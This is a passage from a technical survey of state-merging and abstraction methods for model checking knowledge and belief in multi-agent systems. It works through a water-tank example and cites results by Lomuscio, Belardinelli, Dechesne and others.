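2. Every cycle in the reduced model contains a state where the algorithm explores all the possible actions, so that it never postpones an action forever.
3. The selected actions do not change any basic fact.
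4. The selected actions do not involve any agent whose knowledge the formula mentions.

Condition 4 was added to handle knowledge. Together, the conditions ensure that for every state the algorithm skips, the reduced model contains another with the same basic facts and the same local states for all the agents whose knowledge matters. Skipping a state therefore does not give these agents any new knowledge about basic facts. Condition 4 also limits where the method is useful. An agent with a clock takes part in every step because its local state changes each time, so the algorithm could not postpone anything when checking a requirement about that agent's knowledge.

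The logic must not contain the operator "at the next step". The reduction changes the number of steps between events, so a formula that counts steps could be true in one model and false in the other. R1 and R2 do not use this operator.

Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu tested the method on the dining cryptographers, with the usual requirement about what a diner must and must not learn. For eight diners, the algorithm reduced the model from 15,116,544 states to 900,864, and the time from 4,723 seconds to 228. When they removed the knowledge operators from the requirement, the reduced model had 608,256 states, so preserving the diner's knowledge made the reduced model about 48% larger.

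These results apply to the linear-time logic. Branching time needs a stricter rule, under which the algorithm must explore either a single action or all of them. In the same example, the version that preserves all branching-time requirements saved less than 1%.

### Filtration: an exact model that comes too late

*Filtration*, a method from modal logic, is another exact way to merge states. It preserves a finite set of formulas chosen in advance. The set must include every part of each formula in it, so a set containing K_V unsafe must also contain "unsafe". Two states belong to the same class if they agree on every formula in the set. For the kind of knowledge used here, agent i cannot distinguish two classes if they agree on every formula in the set that begins with K_i.

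For the set consisting of "unsafe" and K_V unsafe, the tank's states fall into three classes:

| Class | unsafe | K_V unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 | false | false |
| w3 | true | false |
| w4 | true | true |

V cannot distinguish the class of w1 and w2 from the class of w3, because K_V unsafe is false in both. It can distinguish w4 from everything else. So w4 is the only world where V knows that the tank is unsafe, as in the original.

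This works for any such set. Suppose K_i φ is in the set and true in a state g. If agent i cannot distinguish g's class from another class, K_i φ is also true in the states of that class, and so is φ, because whatever an agent knows is true. So i still knows φ after merging. Conversely, if i cannot distinguish g from s in the original model, it knows the same things in both, so it cannot distinguish their classes either. Merging therefore never removes a possibility that made K_i φ false. Formulas about time need more care, especially those with AF, because merging states can create a loop in which the expected event never happens.

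A set of n formulas produces at most 2^n classes, even if the original model is infinite. Logicians use this to prove that if a formula about knowledge is true somewhere in some model, it is also true somewhere in a finite model, and they can calculate a maximum size for that model from the formula. A program can then decide whether the formula can be true by searching every model up to that size.

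However, filtration is no use for checking a particular system. The three-state model gives the right answer, but to put w3 and w4 into different classes, the engineer must first work out on the full model that K_V unsafe is false in w3 and true in w4. The check of R2 was supposed to find this out.

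## Can one simplified model both prove and refute knowledge claims?

An engineer could shrink the tank system to two states by merging w1 and w2, where the tank is safe, into a state called Safe, and w3 and w4, where it is unsafe, into a state called Unsafe. Whether V knows that the tank is unsafe then has no single answer in Unsafe, because V knows it in w4 but not in w3. A model checker that can return only "true" or "false" will be wrong about either w3 or w4. With a *three-valued semantics*, a model checker can return "undefined" here and still give definite answers elsewhere.

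To do this, the simplified model keeps two records of what each agent considers possible. Let X and Y be merged states, and count only their reachable members:

- Y is a *may* possibility for agent i in X if i cannot distinguish at least one state in X from some state in Y.
- Y is a *must* possibility for agent i in X if, for every state in X, there is some state in Y that i cannot distinguish from it.

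The may possibilities over-approximate what the agent considers possible, and the must possibilities under-approximate it. The truth clause for K_i uses both:

- K_i φ is true in X if φ is true in all of i's may possibilities.
- K_i φ is false in X if φ is false in at least one of i's must possibilities.
- Otherwise K_i φ is undefined in X.

Both definite answers carry over to every reachable state in X. Any state that i cannot distinguish from a member of X lies in one of the may possibilities, so if φ is true in all the may possibilities, i knows φ. If φ is false in a must possibility, every member of X is indistinguishable to i from some state where φ is false, so i does not know φ in any member of X.

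In the two-state model, Safe is a may possibility for V in Unsafe, because V cannot tell w3 from w1. It is not a must possibility, because V can tell w4 from every state with a safe tank. K_V unsafe is therefore undefined in Unsafe, and so is R2, the requirement that V never knows the tank is unsafe.

The answer changes if the gauge sometimes raises a false alarm. Safe then includes a state where the bit is 1, which V cannot distinguish from w4, so Safe becomes a must possibility. K_V unsafe is false in Unsafe, and R2 is true. Two states are enough to prove that V never learns the secret, which an over-approximation alone could not do.

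For the original gauge, the engineer can get a definite answer by separating w3 from w4 again. In w4, V's only may possibility is w4 itself, so K_V unsafe is true there and R2 is false. Partition refinement produced the same three states. Unlike an exact reduction, the three-valued model can leave w1 and w2 merged even if C's knowledge also matters. K_C safe is then undefined in the merged state, Safe, because it is true in w1 but false in w2, while K_C unsafe still has a definite value in every state.

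### When a basic fact is undefined

Merging can also leave a basic fact without a single truth value. Safe combines w1, where "reading ok" is true, with w2, where it is false. The method behind the ACTLK theorem drops such a fact from the model, while three-valued methods keep it and mark it undefined.

Most of them combine the values by rules that go back to the logician Stephen Kleene. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undefined. Negation swaps true and false and leaves undefined unchanged. Wang (2010), in *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics*, points out that this is safe because later replacing an undefined value with true or false never reverses a definite answer. But the rules leave some obvious truths undefined. For example, "The reading is ok or it is not ok" is undefined in Safe, although it is true in both w1 and w2.

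In *Abstractions of multi-agent systems*, Enea and Dima applied Kleene's values to the temporal logic of knowledge and proved several preservation results. According to *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2016), Enea and Dima's semantics does not pair an over-approximation with an under-approximation. It therefore preserves only formulas that refer to all possibilities throughout, or to some possibilities throughout. R2 mixes the two, because AG refers to all paths and ¬K_V unsafe refers to some state that V considers possible.

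### Merging agents too

The may and must clauses above come from *Refinement of Kripke Models for Dynamics* (Dechesne, Orzan and Wang, 2008), whose method can also merge agents and basic facts. A merged agent has a may possibility if any of the original agents has it, and a must possibility only if all of them do.

Suppose we keep the four states of the tank system and merge C and V into one agent, A. In w4, K_A unsafe is true, so C and V both know that the tank is unsafe. In w3, K_A unsafe is false, because neither C nor V can rule out w2. In w1, K_A safe is undefined, because C knows that the tank is safe and V does not.

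This shrinks the model most when many agents play the same role. In one of Dechesne and colleagues' examples, a television company broadcasts each bit reversed, which only registered viewers know. With ten registered and ten unregistered viewers, the full model has 2^21 states, about two million, because it records the broadcast bit and one bit for each viewer. The simplified model has one viewer of each kind and six states, however many viewers there are. This is enough to prove that after a broadcast every registered viewer knows the intended bit and no unregistered viewer does. The claim about unregistered viewers depends on must possibilities. Dechesne and colleagues expect these to be common in models of knowledge, since an agent with little information cannot tell most states apart.

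Wang gives an even smaller model for the muddy children puzzle. Before anyone speaks, two states are enough to show that a particular child does not know whether they are muddy. The child is muddy in one state and clean in the other and cannot tell the two apart, and every fact about the other children is undefined. With 20 children, the full model has more than a million states. But the small model does not work for the rest of the puzzle. When the father announces that at least one child is muddy, his statement is true in one state and undefined in the other, so it rules out neither.

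Dechesne and colleagues designed their method with such announcements in mind. In a full model, a true public announcement removes every state where the announced statement is false. In a simplified model, the statement may be undefined in a merged state, so the announcement might remove all, some or none of the original states merged into it. Their method keeps such a merged state but no longer counts it as a must possibility.

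The tank example shows why this is necessary. If somebody announces that the gauge is silent only when the tank is unsafe, the full model loses w2, so C now knows in w3 that the tank is unsafe. In the simplified model with the states Safe, w3 and w4, the announcement is undefined in Safe, because it is true in w1 and false in w2. If Safe remained a must possibility for C in w3, K_C unsafe would wrongly be false there. Under the rule, K_C unsafe becomes undefined in w3.

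In the muddy children puzzle with three children, Dechesne and colleagues reduce the eight states to five by ignoring whether child 3 is muddy whenever child 1 or child 2 is. If all three are muddy, the smaller model is still enough to prove that children 1 and 2 know they are muddy after the father's announcement and two rounds in which nobody steps forward. It is not enough to prove the same for child 3, because "child 3 is muddy" is undefined when children 1 and 2 are muddy.

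Their first theorem is that any formula about knowledge and announcements that is true or false in the simplified model has the same value in the full model, once the names of the merged agents and facts are replaced. They also prove a converse for models in which each agent has only finitely many possibilities in each state. If every true or false value carries over, the two models satisfy the may and must conditions, so no weaker conditions would guarantee that these values carry over.

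The hard part is building the model. Showing that Safe is a must possibility for V requires knowing that each state in Unsafe has a partner the system can reach. In a large system, that may be as hard as the original problem. The 2008 paper leaves generating the models automatically and adapting the method to interpreted systems for future work, and Wang's thesis still listed both two years later.

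### Counting ignorance only where the fact is false

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, avoid this difficulty by not using must possibilities for knowledge. Since an agent cannot know something false, they count K_i φ as false in a state only if φ is false there. K_i φ is true under the usual condition and undefined in all other cases.

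They merge each agent's local states and actions separately, much as Cohen and colleagues do, but may merge two local states only if the agent has the same actions available in both. They prove that any requirement found true or false in the abstract model has the same value in the concrete one. The theorem covers requirements about time, individual and common knowledge, and what groups of agents can bring about.

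One abstract model of the tank can then settle both R1 and R2. If the engineer merges only C's readings "none" and "alarm", R1 is true, as it was under the ordinary semantics. R2 is false because K_V unsafe is true in w4, which the system can always reach. Both answers are correct for the full system.

If the engineer merges V's two bit values instead, the ordinary semantics wrongly makes R2 true. Under the 2015 semantics, K_V unsafe is false in w1 and w2, where the tank is safe, and undefined in w3 and w4, so R2 is undefined. R2 is also undefined if the engineer merges the actions a2 and a4, the other merger that wrongly made R2 true.

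Lomuscio and Michaliszyn considered the more obvious rule that K_i φ is false if φ is false in some state the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. They rejected it because a claim that is false in the simplified model could then be true in the original. In the model with V's bits merged, for example, the rule would make K_V unsafe false in w4, even though V does know it there.

Their rule also lets the check run in polynomial time in the size of the model. For each part of the formula, the checker computes one set of states where that part is true and another where it is false. For K_i φ, it finds the first set by the usual labelling procedure and, for the second, reuses the set where φ is false.

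One example of the savings is a system in which a sender transmits 32 bits, which has about 10^19 reachable states. Merging reduces these to four when the requirement is that the sender and the channel can ensure that the receiver knows the value of a given bit in its own copy. But a receiver always knows its own copy, so the example illustrates the merging better than the treatment of knowledge.

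In *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* (2016), the same two researchers extend the method to systems with infinitely many states and implement it in a tool called MCMAS-PA. They keep the strict condition for falsity and say the method would be unsound without it.

Under this condition, the method can never establish that an agent is ignorant of a true fact. ¬K_i φ is true only if K_i φ is false, which requires φ to be false. R2 can therefore be true only if the tank is never unsafe. In the system with false alarms, V never learns the secret, yet R2 is undefined even if the engineer merges nothing. The same problem appears in Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's first example, which has two states that agent 2 cannot tell apart. A fact q is true in one and false in the other, so agent 2 does not know q, but K_2 q is undefined in the state where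 q is true.

In effect, to prove a requirement, the method replaces K_i φ with φ wherever K_i occurs negatively. To prove "close the valve whenever you know that the tank is unsafe", AG(K_C unsafe → close), it must prove AG(unsafe → close). A controller that leaves the valve open when the gauge is silent satisfies the original requirement in w3, because it does not know that the tank is unsafe, but the method cannot prove this. For the dining cryptographers, the method could prove that the diners learn that one of them paid, but not that they fail to learn which one. It can therefore find violations of secrecy, but it can prove that an agent does not know φ only when φ is false.

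### Ordering local states by information

Belardinelli and Lomuscio's 2016 method can prove that an agent does not know something true, but only for some ways of merging states. In a system with no merged states, its results match those of the usual semantics.

One approach lets an agent's classes of local states overlap and orders them by how informative they are, with a smaller class inside a larger one being more informative. In one example, two agents each hold an integer, x or y, and see only their own. The classes for x include −4 < x < 5 and the smaller −4 < x ≤ 3.

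This order determines the may and must possibilities. The larger class is a must possibility from the smaller, because any x in the smaller class is also in the larger. The smaller class is only a may possibility from the larger, because x could be 4. In general, t is a must possibility for agent i in s if i's class in s lies inside its class in t. It is a may possibility if some reachable abstract state gives i a class that lies inside both. The clauses for K_i are the same as in Dechesne and colleagues' method.

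If the classes do not overlap, the may and must possibilities are both all the reachable abstract states that put the agent in the same class. Without a further condition, this can give wrong results. For example, without C, the tank system has three reachable combinations of the tank's condition and V's bit: (safe, 0), (unsafe, 0) and (unsafe, 1). If the engineer merges the bit's two values, V is in the same class whether the tank is safe or not. A safe tank is then a must possibility even when the tank is unsafe, so K_V unsafe is false everywhere and R2 wrongly comes out true.

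Belardinelli and Lomuscio exclude such cases by requiring the abstraction to be *admissible*:

> If two concrete global states belong to the same abstract state, each must be reachable from the other.

The condition covers every combination of local states, including combinations that never occur. Merging V's bits puts (safe, 0) and (safe, 1) into one abstract state. Because (safe, 1) never occurs, the system cannot reach it from (safe, 0), so the abstraction is not admissible. If the gauge can raise false alarms, all four combinations occur and each is reachable from the others. The same merging is then admissible, and it correctly proves R2.

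The table compares the answers for R2 after the engineer leaves out C and merges V's bits.

| Method | Original gauge (R2 is false) | Gauge with false alarms (R2 is true) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantics | true | true |
| Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015) | undefined | undefined |
| Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2016), ignoring admissibility | true | true |
| Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2016), with admissibility | merging not allowed | true |

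Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that when an admissible abstraction gives a definite answer, true or false, the same answer holds for the original system. This applies to every formula about individual, common and distributed knowledge, whether K occurs positively or negatively. Their logic has no operators for time, and they note that admissibility would not in general be enough to preserve temporal requirements. But they count a formula as true of a system if it is true in every reachable state, so the method can still handle requirements like R1 and R2, where AG appears only at the front.

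As written, the formal definition is stricter than the quoted version because it also requires every global state to be reachable from itself in at least one step. The combination (safe, 1) in the original tank system cannot be reached from itself, so even an abstraction that merged nothing would be inadmissible. The explanation in words avoids this problem because it covers only reaching one state from any *other*.

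### What admissibility rules out

Suppose an engineer puts two of agent i's local states, l and l′, into one class. Let g be any combination of local states for the environment and the other agents. The global states (l, g) and (l′, g) then belong to the same abstract state, so admissibility requires each to be reachable from the other. This means l occurs with g if and only if l′ does, so the agent learns the same about the environment and the other agents from l as from l′.

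This explains why admissible merging cannot lose anything that an agent knows about the others. It also means that an engineer can merge very little. If V's screen displayed a new random digit next to the bit each time, unrelated to anything else, the engineer could merge the ten digits. But V's bits can be merged in the system with false alarms only because we left out C. With C in the model, (safe, ok, 0) occurs and (safe, ok, 1) does not, so the merging is no longer admissible, even though R2 does not mention C.

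Irreversible steps are another obstacle. In the bit-transmission protocol, the sender's value never changes, so the system cannot get from a state with the value 18 to one with the value 19. Merging all values other than 17, which made the protocol small enough to check by hand, is therefore not admissible. The card game's simplification is not admissible either, because players never take back a card they have played.

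Clocks and logs are an even bigger obstacle. If any agent has a clock, or a log that grows at every step, its local state never repeats. Two different global states with the same time or log can never be reached from each other, so the engineer cannot merge any two local states of *any* agent. This seriously limits the method for secrecy requirements, because the cautious way to check them is to assume the outsider remembers everything.

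Belardinelli and Lomuscio conjecture that admissibility holds in most cases of interest, but say this needs further study. The examples above suggest that it is rare. Their own example is also doubtful. In it, the integers x and y both start at 0, and the goal is to prove that agent 1 knows y ≤ 3 whenever x ≤ 3. They argue that the abstraction is admissible because every state of the system can be reached from every other. If those states included every combination of x and y, the system could reach x = 0 with y = 100, and agent 1 could not know that y ≤ 3. The reachability claim would therefore have to be limited to states that actually occur, which is weaker than their definition requires.

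### Checking reachability separately

Admissibility ensures that every abstract state the checker uses as evidence of ignorance contains a state that the system can reach and that matches the agent's exact local state. But it requires this of every abstract state, which is far more than a particular proof of ignorance needs.

A later paper, *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017), drops the requirement that merged states be reachable from each other. It keeps separate records of the steps that agents may and must be able to take, and both definite answers carry over. However, it addresses a different problem, since its logic describes what groups of agents can achieve and has no knowledge operator K_i.

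*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) studies programs in which knowledge and reachability depend on each other. It bounds reachability with two sets of states, a smaller set that the program must be able to reach and a larger set that it may be able to reach. K_i φ is true if φ is true in every indistinguishable state in the larger set, and false if φ is false in some indistinguishable state in the smaller set.

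In one of their examples, an agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. The program can take any one of these steps whose condition is met:

- If the agent knows that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If the agent knows that x is not 3, set x to 2.
- Under any circumstances, set x to 1.

At first, only x = 0 is certainly reachable, and nothing is ruled out. The last step has no condition, so x = 1 is also certainly reachable. This means the agent doesn't know that x is not 1, so the program can never set x to 3. Once x = 3 is ruled out, the agent knows that x is not 3, so x = 2 is certainly reachable. The set of certainly reachable values and the set of values not ruled out are now both {0, 1, 2}.

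Knapp and colleagues prove that the two sets only move closer together, and that they always end up equal if every agent can tell the time. Otherwise a gap may remain. For instance, if the program consists only of "if you know that x is not 1, set x to 3" and "if you know that x is not 3, set x to 1", the method never determines whether 1 or 3 is reachable.

Their method doesn't merge states, so it doesn't make a model smaller, but a similar lower bound on the reachable states could supply what the must possibilities at the start of this section require. To prove R2 with V's bits merged, an engineer would only need to show that each bit V can have while the tank is unsafe can also occur while it is safe. In the original system, V's bit is never 1 while the tank is safe, so the proof fails. With false alarms, it can be, and the proof succeeds even with C in the model.

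## How is a good simplified model found, and repaired when it fails?

The methods so far assume that someone has already chosen which states to merge, and the result of a check can depend on that choice. Merging C's readings none and alarm preserves R1, the requirement that C knows the tank is safe whenever the reading is ok, but merging ok and none does not. An engineer can see this easily with four states. For ten gauges with 10^30 combinations of readings, the engineer needs a program that proposes groups of states to merge and corrects them when they fail.

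### Sorting local states by questions

*Data abstraction* divides the values of a variable into ranges, such as low, normal and high pressure, but someone has to know where the boundaries should go. *Predicate abstraction* takes them from the system's description. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a state, and two states belong to the same class if every question on a list has the same answer for both. Suppose C's program opens the valve at readings below 100 and sounds a siren at 150 or more. The questions are "is the reading below 100?" and "is it below 150?" Every number below 100 is also below 150, so only three of the four combinations of answers are possible, and there are three classes. A list of k questions gives at most 2^k classes, even if the gauge can show infinitely many numbers.

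Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's tool MCMAS-PA automates this for agents whose variables can be any whole number. It collects the conditions that appear in the agents' programs and in the requirement, and constructs the finite model with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. If the answer is undefined, meaning that the simplified model doesn't show whether the requirement holds, the tool has no further step.

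Some values are safe to merge because the system treats them all alike, as a security protocol may treat the random numbers it sends. Cohen, Dam and colleagues found a way to detect such symmetry from the text of an MCMAS program alone. Their method preserves formulas about time and knowledge, and they report exponential reductions in time and memory on NSPK, an authentication protocol.

### Why each question must concern one agent

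In the tank example, the gauge can stick at ok, so C has the same reading in w1, where the tank is safe, and in w5, where it is not. An engineer might sort C's local states by whether the reading is correct, but that depends on both C's reading and the tank's condition, which belongs to the environment. C can then tell w1 from w5 in the abstract model, because the reading is correct in w1 and wrong in w5. As a result, C knows in w1 that the tank is safe, which the real controller does not know, and the ACTLK theorem no longer applies.

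The engineer could instead group global states by the answer and leave C's local states alone, but an ordinary tool such as MCMAS could not process the result as a system of agents. A better solution is to give the environment its own copy of the reading, so that the question is only about the environment's local state.

Facts that compare two agents remain a problem. Suppose the requirement mentions "the receiver's number equals the sender's", and the numbers can be any integers. If the simplified model groups each agent's numbers into finitely many classes, at least one of the sender's classes shares infinitely many values with one of the receiver's. Two numbers in those classes may be equal or different, so the fact is undefined there however many questions the engineer adds.

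### The repair loop

Engineers seldom find the right classes at the first attempt. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in 2000 for requirements about time, starts with a very coarse model and improves it only where necessary:

1. Build a model that keeps little more than the facts in the requirement.
2. Check the requirement. If it is an ACTLK formula and it is true, stop, because it is also true in the full system.
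3. If it is false, take the counterexample and look for a matching one in the full system. If there is one, stop, because the violation is real.
4. If there is none, find the point where the match breaks down, split a class there, and return to step 2.

If the full system is finite, the loop must end, since in the worst case it splits everything and recovers the full system.

A counterexample to K_i φ needs two runs, as in the example of Bob and the prime number, and they end in states that agent i supposedly cannot distinguish. Either run can be spurious, and so can the match between the agent's local states at the end.

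The two mergers that made R1 false show both kinds of failure. When the engineer merges C's readings ok and none, and the environment keeps a record of the signal, the counterexample consists of w1 and w3. The real system can reach both, but C's reading differs between them, so the match is spurious, and splitting C's class repairs it. When the engineer merges the actions a1 and a3, the counterexample pairs w1 with a state that no run of the real system reaches. Splitting C's local states further would not help, so the engineer has to separate the actions.

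### Checking a counterexample that branches

Koleini and colleagues automated the loop for requirements of the form AG φ in ACTLK. Their tool represents a system with true-or-false variables, merges states by hiding variables, and splits merged states by restoring some of the hidden variables. They credit Zhou, Sun and Liu with earlier work on the same problem, but describe that 2011 paper as abstract and mainly about constructing branching counterexamples.

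A merged state can stand for many real ones, so the tool tracks sets of real states. It starts with the initial states that fit the start of the counterexample, then repeatedly computes which states the real actions can reach and keeps those that fit the next step. If the set becomes empty, the run is spurious. When the counterexample moves to a state that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one, the tool also follows the run that reaches that other state. It then keeps only the end states where i's local state also occurs in the current set.

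This is not enough if the counterexample forks. One of Koleini and colleagues' examples, translated to the tank, is the requirement that whenever the tank is safe, either C knows it or the pump runs forever. Suppose a merged state has two members:

- In one, C knows that the tank is safe, but the pump may stop.
- In the other, C does not know that the tank is safe, but the pump never stops.

Each member of the merged state satisfies the requirement, but the merged state seems to violate it because one branch of the counterexample shows the pump stopping and the other shows C in doubt. Both branches exist in the real system but start from different states. The tool therefore works backwards along each branch to find the members from which that branch is possible, and classifies the counterexample as spurious if no member allows both.

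Koleini and colleagues' proof that the check is exact has a gap. The check looks for a common member at each merged state separately, which is enough if the counterexample forks at only one state. If there is a second fork further along, the only member that fits the first fork may not lead to the only one that fits the second. The check can therefore accept a counterexample that the real system doesn't have, but it never rejects a real one.

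To repair the model, the tool compares the states where the search got stuck with the states it needed to reach. It looks for the shortest condition that separates the two sets, then restores the variables in that condition. The table gives results for the conference-reviewing software, where an author can work out who her reviewer is.

| Requirement, once all papers have reviewers | Full model | With refinement | Repairs |
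|---|---|---|---|
| The author knows who her reviewer is | 6,546 seconds | 174 seconds | 12 |
| The author does not know who her reviewer is | 6,577 seconds | 148 seconds | 7 |

The final models were much smaller than the original, and MCMAS usually checked them in less than a hundredth of a second. Constructing the full model at the start took much of the remaining time, so the approach helps less when that model is too large to construct.

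For the ignorance requirement in the table, the tool needs the user's help. A model checker returns a counterexample only when a requirement fails, so when merging wrongly makes an ignorance requirement true, there is no counterexample to examine. The user then chooses which of the author's hidden variables to restore, and the tool checks again. It stops when it finds a real violation, as it did here, or when the author's local state is complete. In the second case, the requirement may still be false in the real system. Variables still hidden elsewhere can make the model reach states that the real system never reaches, and one such state can be enough to remove the agent's knowledge, as with the merger of a2 and a4.

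### Repairing an undefined answer

With a three-valued model, the loop can start from an undefined answer instead of a counterexample. *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2016) gives such a procedure for the kind of model that MCMAS-PA builds. The procedure first searches for a *failure pair*, which consists of an abstract state and a part of the requirement that is undefined there, even though all of that part's subparts have definite values wherever they matter. The undefined value must then come from the structure of the model.

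Suppose the engineer merges V's two bit values in the tank system. R2, the requirement that V never knows the tank is unsafe, is then undefined. The fact "unsafe" has a definite value everywhere, but K_V unsafe (V knows the tank is unsafe) is undefined where the tank is unsafe, so this is the failure pair. The procedure picks two local states from V's class, bit 0 and bit 1, and looks for a question that separates them.

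It finds the question with a *Craig interpolant*. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only symbols that occur in both. V's two local states involve only V's variables, so the interpolant and the new question do too. Here the question is whether the bit is 1. Adding this question makes K_V unsafe true in w4, and R2 is correctly false.

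Belardinelli and colleagues expect enough splitting to settle K_i φ eventually. Splitting cannot settle it when the agent really is ignorant of a true fact, because they keep the 2015 semantics, which leaves such ignorance undefined even in the full model. The procedure also addresses only the match between local states. For a failure pair with K_i, it does not test whether the real system can reach the other state, whereas Koleini and colleagues' check does.

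Their worked example is an auction in which each bid raises the price by 1 and each bidder stops at a private limit. The initial questions for a bidder are whether the latest bid is 0 and whether it is below the bidder's limit. These questions are enough to prove that the bidders can together arrange to buy the item for 1 within two rounds, but they leave undefined whether the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end.

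Suppose a bidder's limit is 10. The bids from 1 to 9 are in one class, and one bid in that class can follow another, so the abstract auction can continue forever. The procedure picks a bid of 1 and a bid of 10 and checks that 10 cannot be the next bid after 1. From the arithmetic it derives the interpolant "the next bid is at most 2", which is true after a bid of 1 and false of 10. The procedure then adds "Is the bid at most 2?" as a new question.

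The answer is still undefined, because any class with two consecutive bids allows the same endless loop. The requirement evaluates to true only after further rounds, when every bid up to the limit has its own class. The final model is finite, but with a limit of a million it would have about a million classes per bidder. The example also shows little about repairing knowledge, because the failure concerns a step in time, even though the requirement mentions common knowledge.

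Belardinelli and colleagues had not implemented the procedure in 2016, and they expected that choosing well among the many possible splits would be hard. For instance, if C's class contains infinitely many readings, a question that separates 17 from 18 may be irrelevant to the tank's safety, and the loop may never end because there are always more values to separate.

### Systems without a size limit

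No repair procedure can succeed on every system with unbounded data. Two variables that can hold any whole number are enough to simulate a Turing machine, so even whether a system ever reaches a given state is undecidable in general. Predicate abstraction can only sometimes find a finite set of questions whose answers determine whether the property holds.

A system can also lack a size limit because the number of agents isn't fixed. *Parameterised verification* asks whether a requirement holds for every number of agents built from the same description. One way to answer this is to find a *cutoff*, a number of agents beyond which adding more doesn't change whether the requirement holds. A few ordinary checks, on systems up to that size, then cover every size.

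There is a simple cutoff for agents that only observe, such as many vendors who each receive a copy of the gauge's signal. Suppose that the agents' actions never affect the environment or each other, and that each agent can start in any of its initial states whatever the others do. Then:

> A CTLK formula about the environment and k of the agents is true in the system with n ≥ k agents if and only if it is true in the system with those k agents alone.

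The proof relates each state of the larger system to the state that remains after deleting the other agents. Every run of the larger system yields a run of the smaller one, and every run of the smaller system extends to a run of the larger one, because the extra agents can do anything their rules permit without affecting the smaller run. Each of the k agents therefore considers the same possibilities in both systems, and the relation is a bisimulation. One vendor is enough to check R2 for any number of vendors, and two are enough to check that one vendor never knows what another knows.

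When agents do affect one another, the smallest system can be misleading. With only two dining cryptographers, a diner who did not pay can tell that the other did once she learns that one of them paid. The protocol hides who paid only when there are at least three diners. A cutoff for such a system therefore needs its own proof. In *Parameterised Verification of Data-aware Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Belardinelli, Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow any number of identical agents, each with infinite data. They show that the problem is semi-decidable for some classes of system, meaning that a program is guaranteed to finish for only one of the two possible answers. Their formalism is for requirements about time.

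*Counter abstraction* shrinks systems of many identical agents by recording only how many agents are in each local state. If 20 vendors each receive a separate bit, the bits have 2^20 combinations, about a million, but the number of vendors with a 1 has only 21 possible values. However, "seven vendors have a 1" doesn't determine which bit vendor 1 has, so vendor 1 no longer has a local state and the knowledge operator K_1 has no meaning. Tracking the agents named in the requirement individually and counting the rest fixes this. With one named vendor, its 2 possible bits and the 20 possible counts for the other 19 vendors give 40 combinations.

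### Letting an expert remove variables

The most practical recent tools have a person choose the classes. In Jamroga and Kim's method, the user names the variables to remove and can limit the removal to certain parts of an agent's program. Their tool, *EasyAbstract*, estimates which values each of these variables can have at each point in the program, and replaces every step that uses the variable with one version for each possible value. It changes the model's description directly, without constructing the full set of global states, and passes the result to UPPAAL, a model checker with a graphical interface.

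*Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* uses a postal election with three candidates as its test case. UPPAAL could check the full model with five voters but ran out of memory with six. After the user removed the voters' memory of their ballots and some information about how the voting papers were delivered, UPPAAL could check the model with eight voters. With five voters, the number of states fell from about 5.1 million to 42,100.

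*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems with real-valued clocks. Its example, based on Estonian elections, includes a coercer who punishes voters. UPPAAL could check the full model with up to four voters and the reduced model with up to six, or seven if there was only one candidate. With four voters and three candidates, the time to check one requirement fell from 369 seconds to 5. The reduction depended on which variables were removed. Removing the election authority's tally and its count of participants did not shrink the model. The most effective version dropped the records of votes and punishments for every voter except one, much as counter abstraction keeps only the named agents.

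The 2025 theorem preserves formulas about all paths, including formulas with time limits, but its logic still has no knowledge operator K_i. The paper's stated plans concern a finer treatment of clocks. Extending the guarantee to what agents must know looks straightforward, at least if an agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation. Removing a variable from one agent's description merges that agent's local states, so the argument for K_i in the ACTLK theorem applies. In practice, UPPAAL cannot check knowledge, so the 2023 paper lists combining it with MCMAS as future work. The extended guarantee would still not cover secrecy requirements.

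## Do requirements about belief survive merging as well as those about knowledge?

A requirement that an agent know something carries over from a merged model to the full one because merging can only add possibilities for the agent to consider. Whether this holds for belief depends on how one defines it. If an agent believes whatever is true in all the states it treats as possible, requirements about belief carry over much as those about knowledge do. If it believes whatever is most plausible, or probable enough, merging can give the agent in the model a belief that the real agent lacks. Logicians who study belief have mostly looked at exact reductions, so the results below on ordinary merging are derived from the definitions unless a source is named.

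### Belief as truth in every accessible state

In the logic KD45, each agent has an *accessibility relation*, which records the states it treats as possible. B_i φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state accessible from it. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, list the conditions that the relation must meet:

- **Serial:** every state has at least one state accessible from it (no contradictory beliefs).
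- **Transitive:** whatever is accessible from an accessible state is itself accessible (positive introspection).
- **Euclidean:** any two states accessible from the same state are accessible from each other (negative introspection).

A belief can be false because the present state need not be accessible from itself. Suppose C's designers regard silence as a bad sign and build C to treat only w3, where the tank is unsafe, as possible when the gauge is silent. When the gauge reads ok, C treats only w1 as possible, and when it gives an alarm, C treats only w4 as possible. In w2, where the gauge is silent and the tank is safe, C wrongly believes that the tank is unsafe.

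The engineer should make a merged state Y accessible from a merged state X whenever some member of Y is accessible from some member of X. The proof for K_i then works for B_i, with "accessible" in place of "indistinguishable". Positive requirements such as AG(attack → B_i simulated) carry over to the full model, but requirements in which B is negative do not.

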